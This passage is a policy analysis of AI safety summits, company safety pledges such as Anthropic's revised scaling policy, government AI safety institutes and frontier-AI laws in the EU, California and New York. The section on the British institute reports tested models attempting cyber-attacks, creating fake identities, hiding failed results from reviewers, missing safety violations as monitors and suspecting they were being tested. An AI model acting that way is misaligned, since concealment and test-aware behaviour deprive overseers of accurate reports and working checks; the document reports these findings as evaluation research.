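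Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have kept a promise without leaving public evidence, so a zero doesn't prove that it left its models unprotected. Of the eight commitments, only the one on public reporting required companies to publish what they had done, and security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges specify what counts as proof and require companies to publish it, for instance in a report six months later.

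The Seoul pledge can be partly checked because it required a document by a fixed date. But the document describes what a company will do, so its existence proves little about what the company has done. Evidence of that would have to come from inside the company or from outsiders with access to it.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety policy and listed several lapses. One set of tests was three days late. Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, which could make the model look less dangerous than it was. Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, so tests run on the same schedule would now comply.

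Some evidence also suggests that the policy changed what Anthropic did. The company says the policy sped up its development of filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, which it turned on for relevant models in May 2025. That same month, it amended a footnote in the policy so that the security standard for those models no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic was taking the policy seriously in both cases, since a company that planned to ignore its rules wouldn't need to amend them. An outsider who checked only whether Anthropic complied with its current policy would miss the amendment.

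### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. It published a short one on 16 April and more detail at the end of that month. In August, 60 British members of Parliament and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments.

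Google had said in the spring that it considered the first release experimental and had already tested the model for safety. When the letter came out, the company replied that it was keeping its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that its own staff and outside testers rigorously checked its models.

Both sides can find support in the text of the pledge. The signatories affirmed that they would "publicly report model or system capabilities, limitations", and promised to be open about how they implemented the pledge. Google did neither for this model when people began using it. But the pledge sets no deadline for reporting on an individual model, so a company could argue that it kept the pledge by publishing three weeks later.

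The "experimental" label is a weaker defence, because the pledge has no exception for experimental models and the label does not change the risk of misuse. If the label were enough to justify postponing the safety information, every developer could use it when a rival was about to launch.

Google probably tested the model before release, as the pledge requires, but failed to give the public timely information about the tests. This is a smaller failure than releasing an untested model, though it still matters because the public had no other way to tell whether the tests had taken place.

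### Anthropic's retreat from a unilateral pause

Anthropic's case is more serious because the company changed what it promised to do. Before 2026, its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, contained a promise that applied whatever its competitors did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) summarised it as a commitment "not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable.

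Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced this promise. The new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest safeguards are now among its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic promises to follow them when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

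Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high either. By the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful models were available. Second, governments had moved towards competitiveness and growth, while action on safety was slow. Third, one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report by the research organisation RAND that found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

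These reasons rest on an argument about competition. If a careful developer pauses and the others don't, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its influence and ability to study the most advanced models. Anthropic could therefore make the world less safe by keeping its promise. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen.

The argument has some force, especially for a pause that would last years. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors, and a promise to stop is only useful if it applies when stopping would hurt the company. Any developer could make the same argument. Unlike the two countries in the repeated game, which start by holding back, Anthropic holds back only once it is confident that the others are doing so. If every developer adopted that rule, none would be the first to hold back.

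Whether the change broke the Seoul pledge depends on two passages. In one, the companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds, with no exception for what competitors do. On its own, this promise conflicts with the new policy. But the companies also reserved the right to change their approach, including this promise, if they gave public reasons. Anthropic gave detailed reasons, so it followed the procedure for making changes even though it gave up much of the pledge's substance. Because the pledge allowed this, it bound the companies only loosely.

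In return, Anthropic has required itself to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models. Outside experts must review the report in some circumstances. The roadmap goals aren't firm commitments, but Anthropic promises to grade its own progress in public.

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, gave a cautiously favourable assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Its researchers thought it better for a company to be honest about its limits than to maintain promises it won't fulfil. They valued the reports, though these still rely largely on the company's own account, and they worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute was much more critical, judging that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

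*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who helped METR devise this kind of policy in 2023, says one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. A firm deadline does this best when the company thinks it can meet it. If the company can't achieve the safeguards, it has to stop, change the rule or pretend to comply. Anthropic openly changed the rule.

### What later versions changed

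Anthropic has revised the policy four times since February but has not restored the promise. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, which was already true and did not oblige it to pause. A second revision that month strengthened outside checks by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, to request external reviews of the risk reports and have a say in who carries them out. In May, Anthropic revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

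Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still states that the company "cannot commit to following" its recommendations for the industry "unilaterally". It was the newest version as of November, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, as well as Anthropic, had weakened or dropped promises to pause. OpenAI's policy, for instance, allows it to adjust its requirements in response to what competitors do. Stelling and colleagues found that some policies had weakened even before Anthropic's change, often without a list of changes or any explanation. So Anthropic can't have started the trend, though it may have made it easier to defend. The policies have also become longer and fuller, partly because laws in the EU and some American states now require frameworks from large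 developers.

In mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause too. All three set the condition that leading companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None specified what would trigger or end a pause, or who would decide. The companies had made their original pledge to governments two years earlier, and were now waiting for one another, and in effect for governments, to make it possible to keep.

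### The New Delhi pledges

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, leading AI developers and several Indian companies made two more voluntary pledges. They would publish anonymised, combined data on how people use their AI systems, so that governments could study the effects on jobs and skills. They would also do more to test models in different languages and cultural settings, particularly in developing countries. Neither pledge addresses severe risks or has a deadline like the one set at Seoul.

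Some of the companies had already started before the summit. Anthropic began publishing data on the use of its models in February 2025, in a series called the Economic Index, and has continued since the summit. OpenAI published a large study of ChatGPT use in September 2025, and that November it released a test of how well models handle Indian languages and culture. This work is useful, but most of it can't be a result of the summit because it came earlier.

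A better test would be whether any signatory first published usage data after February 2026, or first delayed a release after that date because its model performed badly in Bengali or Swahili. Public scorecards do not yet track these pledges. The Future of Life Institute's July index has indicators for the Seoul commitments, the G7's reporting scheme and the EU's code of practice, but none for the New Delhi pledges.

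## The institutions the summits produced

A government that wants to check for itself whether companies keep their safety promises needs access to the models, people who can test them and money to pay those people. Since 2023 about ten governments have set up AI safety institutes for this purpose. These institutes, the network that links them and a regular scientific report are the most tangible results of the summits. The institutes have developed unevenly. Britain spends about $80 million a year on its institute, while the American one gets $10 million and has stopped publishing its results.

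### How the British institute began

Rishi Sunak's government began building what became the AI Safety Institute before it announced a summit. In April 2023 it created the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million, and in November it turned the taskforce into the institute under the same chair, Ian Hogarth. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development was "surprising even to them". Because the money and the team were already in place, the Bletchley summit deserves credit mainly for the companies' promise to let the institute test their models.

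*Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, the UK government's founding document for the institute, gives several reasons for having a public testing body. Developers did their own safety research, but to no common standard. Some tests also require highly sensitive knowledge that only governments have. For example, a tester has to know how to make a nerve agent to judge whether a model's instructions for one would work. Ministers would also struggle to regulate a technology they understood poorly.

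By February 2024 the institute had two dozen researchers and partnerships with 22 organisations, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). That April it publicly released Inspect, its software for testing language models. A month later it published its first results, on models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology and on how well their safeguards worked. The AI Security Institute reported evaluating 16 models in its first year. It also tests models that are already public, so we can't tell from that figure how many it tested before release.

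The best guide to the British institute's running costs is the budget of its American counterpart. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts that budget, $10 million a year, at about an eighth of the British one. That implies about $80 million a year for the British institute, or roughly £60 million, which fits the £240 million from the 2025 spending review if the money has to last four years. The £120 million that the Treasury added in October 2026 should raise the annual figure. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) gives a much larger figure of £500 million from the latest Budget, but this also pays for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils.

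### From safety to security

In February 2025, a few days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Some observers took the new name as a sign that the institute would leave aside ethical subjects such as biased algorithms and free speech. Others feared a broader retreat, since Britain had just refused to sign the summit's statement.

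The institute's later work doesn't support the broader fear. The AI Security Institute's publications from about two weeks of spring 2026 include an update on whether models would sabotage AI safety research and a study of how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour. They also include a test of the hacking abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step cyber-attacks from start to finish. Another paper is about sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, which is hardly a security subject. The new name may have narrowed the agenda slightly, but the institute continued its research on models that escape their developers' control.

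### Access to models before release

The institute depends on companies to give it access to their models. Politico reported that in April 2024 many companies had still not given it early access to their most advanced models, despite the promise at Bletchley. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, said many companies were waiting for the British and American institutes to agree on common procedures.

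Access seems to have improved since then. In June 2026 a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The institute's evaluation of Mythos in April had shown that the model could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work after the evaluation (Reuters, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*, 2026).

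Companies can also stop cooperating. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes an exchange in Parliament after Andy Burnham became prime minister in July. Ed Davey, the leader of the Liberal Democrats, asked him about a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute. If the newspaper was right, Anthropic declined to cooperate on this model after doing so on at least two others. Three years after Bletchley, testing before release is still voluntary, so the institute had no legal way to insist.

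Access to a model doesn't give the UK's AI Security Institute any control over what the company does with it. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* points out that the institute's findings are non-binding and that institutes in different countries use different methods. A model can therefore pass one institute's tests and fail another's, and the company can still release it.

### What the directors told the prime minister

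The institute measures danger partly by the length of hacking task that a model can complete on its own. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that the institute first found this length doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and the strongest models since then have improved even faster. A five-month doubling time multiplies the length by more than five in a year, compared with about 2.8 for an eight-month doubling time.

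The institute has also tested whether models misbehave without being told to. Eastern Eye reports that in recent tests they did, attempting cyber-attacks, creating fake identities and hiding what they were doing.

On 29 November 2026 the directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page warning. The government published it the next day, and the directors also posted it on the institute's website. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems without human involvement. The directors wrote that companies already use AI to build their next models and that this seems to be speeding up development. They believed that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", but were "highly uncertain". Burnham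 read this passage out to a parliamentary committee, as transcribed in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026).

*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) gives evidence for both halves of the argument. The first half is that AI is doing more of the research. Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it pays its researchers, excluding pay in shares. Nobody outside the companies has audited either figure.

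The second half is that methods of control are weak. The directors told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making sure a model always acts as its developers intend. The institute's tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra support this claim. The model hid failed results from reviewers. The testers also had it review transcripts that contained known safety violations. It missed the violations in 19% of the transcripts, and in 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. Perhaps the written reasoning made the violations look justified. These misses matter because companies increasingly use AI to check the work of other AI.

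In 85% of runs, GPT-6.2 Astra also suspected that it was being tested. A model that can tell a test from real use may behave better in the test, which makes good results less reassuring and complicates the work of an organisation that mainly tests models.

The letter immediately influenced what the prime minister said. Burnham told the committee that humans have to stay in control of AI, and set out principles on control, openness, independent checks and public benefit. He wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" based on them when Britain chairs the group in 2027. He also offered the institute's expertise to other governments and asked it to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami on 14 and 15 December. These are still only plans, but they are good evidence that the institute's work reaches the top of government. They also suited Burnham, who had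 promised in September to put AI at the top of his G20 agenda.

Members of Parliament have found it harder to get the institute's attention. In September the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and had only just received a confirmation. If MPs who are supposed to scrutinise the institute have to wait that long, its public reports matter more.

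### The American centre

President Biden's administration founded the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit, just after he signed an executive order on AI. It belonged to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a part of the Commerce Department that writes technical standards. More than 200 companies and other organisations joined a consortium to support it. In March 2024 the institute got a budget of $10 million. The administration asked for more, but Congress made cuts instead.

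The Trump administration scrapped plans for the institute's staff to attend the Paris summit. In June 2025 it renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would still evaluate models for national security risks, but it would also represent American interests against "burdensome" foreign regulation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation.

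This looked much more like a retreat than the British renaming did, but testing continued here too. The centre then published evaluations of Chinese models that the Wilson Center later praised, so the change of administration may have affected which models it tested more than the technical work.

According to ABC News, the centre got a new director in April 2026, who lost the job within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has run the centre on an acting basis since then. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of AI systems. In October, the administration renamed the centre again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

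The White House has meanwhile taken more control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently begun receiving informal reports from CAISSI's staff. Both accounts rely on unnamed people, but both point to greater White House control.

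Critics fear that political appointees could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Burnham's government also moved responsibility for the British institute to the prime minister's department in July, and the institute still published a blunt warning four months later, so the reporting line alone doesn't show whether the centre is independent. Whether it ever criticises an American model would be better evidence, but outsiders can't see that while the centre publishes nothing.

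| | British institute | American centre |
|---|---|---|
| Name at the start | AI Safety Institute | AI Safety Institute |
| Current name | AI Security Institute, since February 2025 | CAISSI, since October 2026 |
| Home in government | Science ministry at first; under the prime minister's department since July 2026 | Commerce Department, with informal reporting to the White House |
| Annual budget | About $80 million | $10 million |
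| Leadership | Permanent director | Acting director |
| Published tests | Continuing | Stopped by August 2026 |

### The bill to secure the American centre

An administration can easily rename, shrink or redirect the American centre because no law defines its job. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, introduced a bill to define that job in law. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would be its fourth name.

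Obernolte thought the $20 million in his own bill "insufficient". He proposed $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also proposed, then withdrew, lifting the bill's cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman also favoured more money. Even $20 million would double the centre's budget, but the bill would not guarantee that funding, because Congress has to appropriate money separately after authorising it.

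The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* also proposes expanding the centre, keeping it within the Commerce Department but giving it its own high-security computers and specialised staff. OpenAI has asked for more money for the centre too, so a lack of support outside the government doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to expansion.

### Institutes in other countries

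The figures for other institutes are patchy, and some are plans made before the institute opened.

| Institute | Start | Legal basis | Money | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | February 2024 | Part of a state agency for information technology | – | About 23 |
| Singapore | Renamed in May 2024 from a centre founded in 2022 | Part of Nanyang Technological University | S$10 million a year | – |
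| EU AI Office | May 2024 | Part of the European Commission, with powers under the AI Act | – | – |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a state research institute for electronics | 10 to 20 billion won a year, tentatively | At least 30 planned |
| Canada | November 2024 | Part of the industry ministry | C$50 million over five years | – |
| India | Announced January 2025 | Part of the IndiaAI Mission, with universities and companies | May use the mission's 20 crore rupees for safety | – |
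| France | January 2025 | Government decision | – | – |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Part of the industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | – |

Outside Britain, the institutions that have a budget mostly receive between $5 million and $15 million a year. The American centre's $10 million would be normal for a country like Canada or Singapore, but most of the companies whose models need testing are based in the United States.

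Judging by the dates, the summits seem to have prompted governments to act sooner. South Korea announced its institute in May 2024, the month it hosted the Seoul summit, and Singapore renamed its existing centre the same month. The French government created its institute ten days before it hosted the Paris summit. Summits don't explain every institution, since the EU needed an AI Office to apply its own law. A government that already has a suitable research centre can also acquire an institute easily by renaming it, as Singapore did.

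### How the institute network works

The network grew out of the annex on safety science that leaders signed at Seoul. Officials founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. It fulfils the leaders' promise, although its members differ slightly from the annex's signatories. Germany and Italy signed the annex but did not join separately from the EU, and Kenya joined although it had not signed.

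A country can be a member without a working institute. Kenya had published no details of one after it joined, and Australia took part for a year before it announced its own. For a joint test in 2025, the Australian government brought in technical help from the national science agency's data unit, a university institute and two specialist organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry.

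The network has no authority over its members. They meet alongside large research conferences, compare methods, run joint tests and write guidance. The work is modest, but it addresses the complaint that every institute tests in its own way.

Suppose two institutes test whether the same AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can break into a company's network. One allows it 50 steps and it fails, while the other allows 200 and it succeeds. Their governments would get opposite advice, even though neither institute made a mistake. The institutes have to agree on the number of steps, or at least report it, before anyone can compare the results.

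The third joint exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led tests of whether agents leak sensitive information or help with fraud, and Britain led tests of their hacking abilities. The exercise was meant to improve the testing of agents and work towards common practices, not to give the public a ranking of safe and unsafe products.

The AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the principles that members had agreed on by the end of 2025. Testers should decide what a test is for before they design it, explain their methods so that others can repeat it, and report how uncertain their results are. They should read the transcripts, because a model may score badly only because the test software broke. They should also test in several languages, since a safeguard that works in one may fail in another.

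Most of this is standard scientific practice, but it is worth writing down because companies and governments have been making decisions based on tests that don't always meet these standards. Members could not agree on some harder questions, including how much to publish about tests for dangerous abilities and whether every test should start from a theory of how harm would occur.

### Why the network dropped "safety" from its name

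In December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's announcement, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributes the change to the group's "evolving priorities" and the pace of AI development. The word "safety" appears in the announcement only as part of the old name. The announcement gives more space to trust, which ministers hoped would encourage people to use AI.

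A simpler explanation than the official one is that the network followed the British and American institutes, which had both dropped "safety" from their names earlier that year. The official explanation gives no reason why measuring AI models should be incompatible with the word. The Trump administration disliked the term, and the other members had good reason to keep the United States in the network, because testing frontier models would be much less useful without the country that produces most of them. If the new name was meant to keep the United States in, it has worked so far, since the country was still a member in 2026.

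The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, during a machine learning conference, and completed their first best-practice document on the schedule Kendall had announced in April. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as advice for independent testers on how to choose a test, make results comparable, get the best performance out of a model and keep proper records. The document builds on guidance from NIST, so American technical work still has some influence on the network even though CAISSI is in difficulty.

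Three members also published papers on questions left open in San Diego. Singapore's institute wrote about testing a whole AI product in realistic conditions, instead of only the model inside it. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible while withholding details that could help someone build a weapon. The French institute advised testers with little money to ask first which decision a test will inform, and to start with quick tests that show whether a longer one is worthwhile.

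The best-practice document comes closest to the safety testing guidelines that ministers had promised in the same city two years earlier. It describes how to measure a dangerous ability but doesn't set a limit on how much of that ability is acceptable. Such limits were part of the Seoul plan for severe-risk thresholds, which the ministers never publicly completed. The charge of retreat therefore has some truth here. The network's technical work has become more detailed since the renaming, but it does not include the judgements that would oblige a government or a company to act.

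### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report from Yoshua Bengio to give later summits a common account of the scientific evidence. The British institute coordinated the interim edition, and Bengio and 95 other experts produced the first full one. Participating governments nominate people to an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report says.

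The International AI Safety Report reviews published research and includes no new tests. It groups the risks into deliberate misuse, technical failures and wider effects on society, such as dependence on a handful of companies. It also records where experts disagree. Its best-known idea is the "evidence dilemma". A government that acts before the evidence is clear may adopt useless rules, but if it waits, it may be too late to prevent the harm.

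The report has to keep up with a technology that changes every few months. A shorter Key Update in October 2025 covered reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and new difficulties in monitoring and controlling AI. The second full edition followed on 3 February 2026, two weeks before the New Delhi summit. It came out about two months before the British institute published its findings on Mythos, so governments need other sources for information on the newest models.

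There is some evidence that governments use the report. In a 2025 letter to Parliament about the AI Security Institute, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, cited the report's warning that risks might come from AI models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. But Kyle ran the department whose institute had coordinated the report's first edition, so he was more likely than most ministers to have read it. A citation in a letter is also weak evidence that the report changed a decision. The evidence would be stronger if a government with no part in producing the report had changed a law, budget or testing programme and given the report as its reason.

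Time reported in February 2026 that the United States, one of the countries that commissioned the report at Bletchley, had withheld its backing from the second edition. The report can still inform other governments, but it is harder to call it a shared account of the evidence when the country with the most advanced AI companies won't endorse it. Even in Britain, when Burnham explained in November what had persuaded him to act, he mentioned his own institute, the AI companies and other leaders, but not the report.

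## Which summit aims became law

At Seoul, companies promised to write a safety framework, follow it and hold back any model whose risks they couldn't reduce enough. The EU, California and New York have since passed laws covering these frameworks. No government has enacted the shared thresholds for severe risk that ministers planned there. Britain, which started the summit series, still has no law on frontier AI.

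Existing laws are only partly a result of the summits. Some legislators had begun drafting before Bletchley, and others were responding to ChatGPT, to failed bills or to one another.

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before the Bletchley summit. The draft dealt with uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The European Parliament and national governments added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations, which became more urgent after ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

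Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, reduce what the law calls systemic risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber-attacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

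The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Ten thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at 40% of their top speed, would perform that many in about a month.

The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. It is voluntary, but following it is an accepted way to show compliance with the Act, and companies that don't sign have to find their own. Signatories give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. They also set criteria for acceptable risk and promise to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. This promise is close to the strongest one in the Seoul pledge and has the same weakness, because each company writes its own criteria. But the AI Office can demand the evidence and order further safeguards, which nobody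 could do under the pledge.

Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. By August 2025 they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty, though the Act still applies to it. Mistral signed even though it had not published the framework it promised at Seoul. The Code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Mistral could therefore comply with the Code and still break its summit pledge.

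The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to demand information and access to models, order changes, and have a model withdrawn from the market. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with companies, which it regards as its "first tool of choice", rather than fines, and it intended to continue them much as before. This may be sensible with cooperative companies, but it also suits an understaffed office. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose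 models by 2030.

The EU has also postponed part of the Act through a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus. Rules for high-risk uses, such as AI that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, will now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026. Rules for AI built into regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The package added a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. It did not change the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, so the part of the Act closest to the summits' safety agenda stayed on schedule.

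The EU AI Act doesn't name the summits, but a passage on systemic risk in its preamble repeats the Bletchley Declaration's warning of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The passage credits only unnamed "international approaches". Negotiators settled the Act's main terms five weeks after the Bletchley summit, so they probably took the phrase from the declaration, though the law was coming anyway.

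### California's SB 53

California's legislature instead made each company's own framework enforceable. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold, and have annual revenue above $500 million.

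California's SB 53 requires such a developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law defines this as a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyber-attack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and the security of model weights. If a developer breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

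Suppose a company's framework states that outside experts will test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons, but the company skips the test on one model. Under the Seoul pledge it would risk bad publicity, but in California it could also face a lawsuit. If the framework had said only that the company "may consider" outside tests, skipping them would probably have broken no rule.

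The law could therefore encourage companies to write vaguer frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and they think it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. The ten compulsory subjects limit this problem, since a company can't leave out thresholds altogether, but they don't determine how strict a threshold has to be.

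SB 53 settles two questions that the Seoul pledge left open. First, a large developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments by the time it releases a model. Google's three-week delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model met the size threshold, and the law makes no exception for releases that a company calls experimental. Second, developers must assess the dangers of using a model inside the company and send summaries to the state's emergency office, by default every three months, though the public can't see them.

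SB 53 doesn't prohibit releasing a dangerous model. A company must withhold one only if its own framework requires it, and the company may change that framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally after SB 53 took effect, and seems to have met the publication requirement.

The fine is also small. At $1 million, it is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover. Other provisions may matter more, such as the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk and the protection for safety staff who report violations. Safety staff are often the only people who could know that a company had ignored its framework.

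SB 53 does not mention the summits. Its opening findings state that publishing frameworks was already an "industry best practice" among major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. Several companies had published theirs to meet the Seoul deadline, so the summit probably gave Californian legislators more frameworks to draw on. The law's more direct causes were local. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* traces it to a working group set up by the governor, and notes that earlier proposals would also have required third-party audits and a "kill switch" for some AI. The best-known of these proposals was SB 1047, which its sponsor introduced three months before the Seoul summit and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

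### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The ban resembled the Seoul promise to hold back dangerous models and a ban in California's vetoed SB 1047.

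New York Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the compromise replaced much of the text with California's but kept several of New York's own provisions. The ban on unreasonably risky releases was dropped. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the agreed amendments in March 2026.

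New York's final law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) finds that it closely follows California's SB 53 but differs on incident reporting, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and repeat violations can cost up to $3 million. New York is also creating an office within its financial regulator with the power to write further rules. This could be the most important difference, because the office can make the duties more precise without a new law.

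California influenced the RAISE Act more than any summit did. Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* quotes a statement that presents the act as a common standard for New York and California "as the federal government lags behind".

### Federal orders in the United States

The federal government once had a binding rule. On 30 October 2023, two days before Bletchley, President Biden signed an executive order that used a Cold War law on defence production to require companies training models with more than 10²⁶ calculations to inform the government and share their safety test results. This went further than the voluntary testing agreed at the summit. Officials had drafted the order before the delegates met, so the summit may have influenced its date but hardly its content.

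President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. A president can revoke a predecessor's order without Congress, so an executive order is a weak way to keep an international promise. The order's 10²⁶ figure reappears in SB 53.

The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from setting their own AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on such rules from a budget bill. In December 2025 the president ordered agencies to challenge state AI laws, partly to get around that defeat. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that Governor Hochul still signed New York's bill soon afterwards.

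An executive order can't repeal a state law, but the administration can sue, attach conditions to federal money or ask Congress to pass a law that overrides the states. California's legislators planned for a federal override. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and companies may report incidents under a federal rule instead if the state finds that rule at least as strict as its own.

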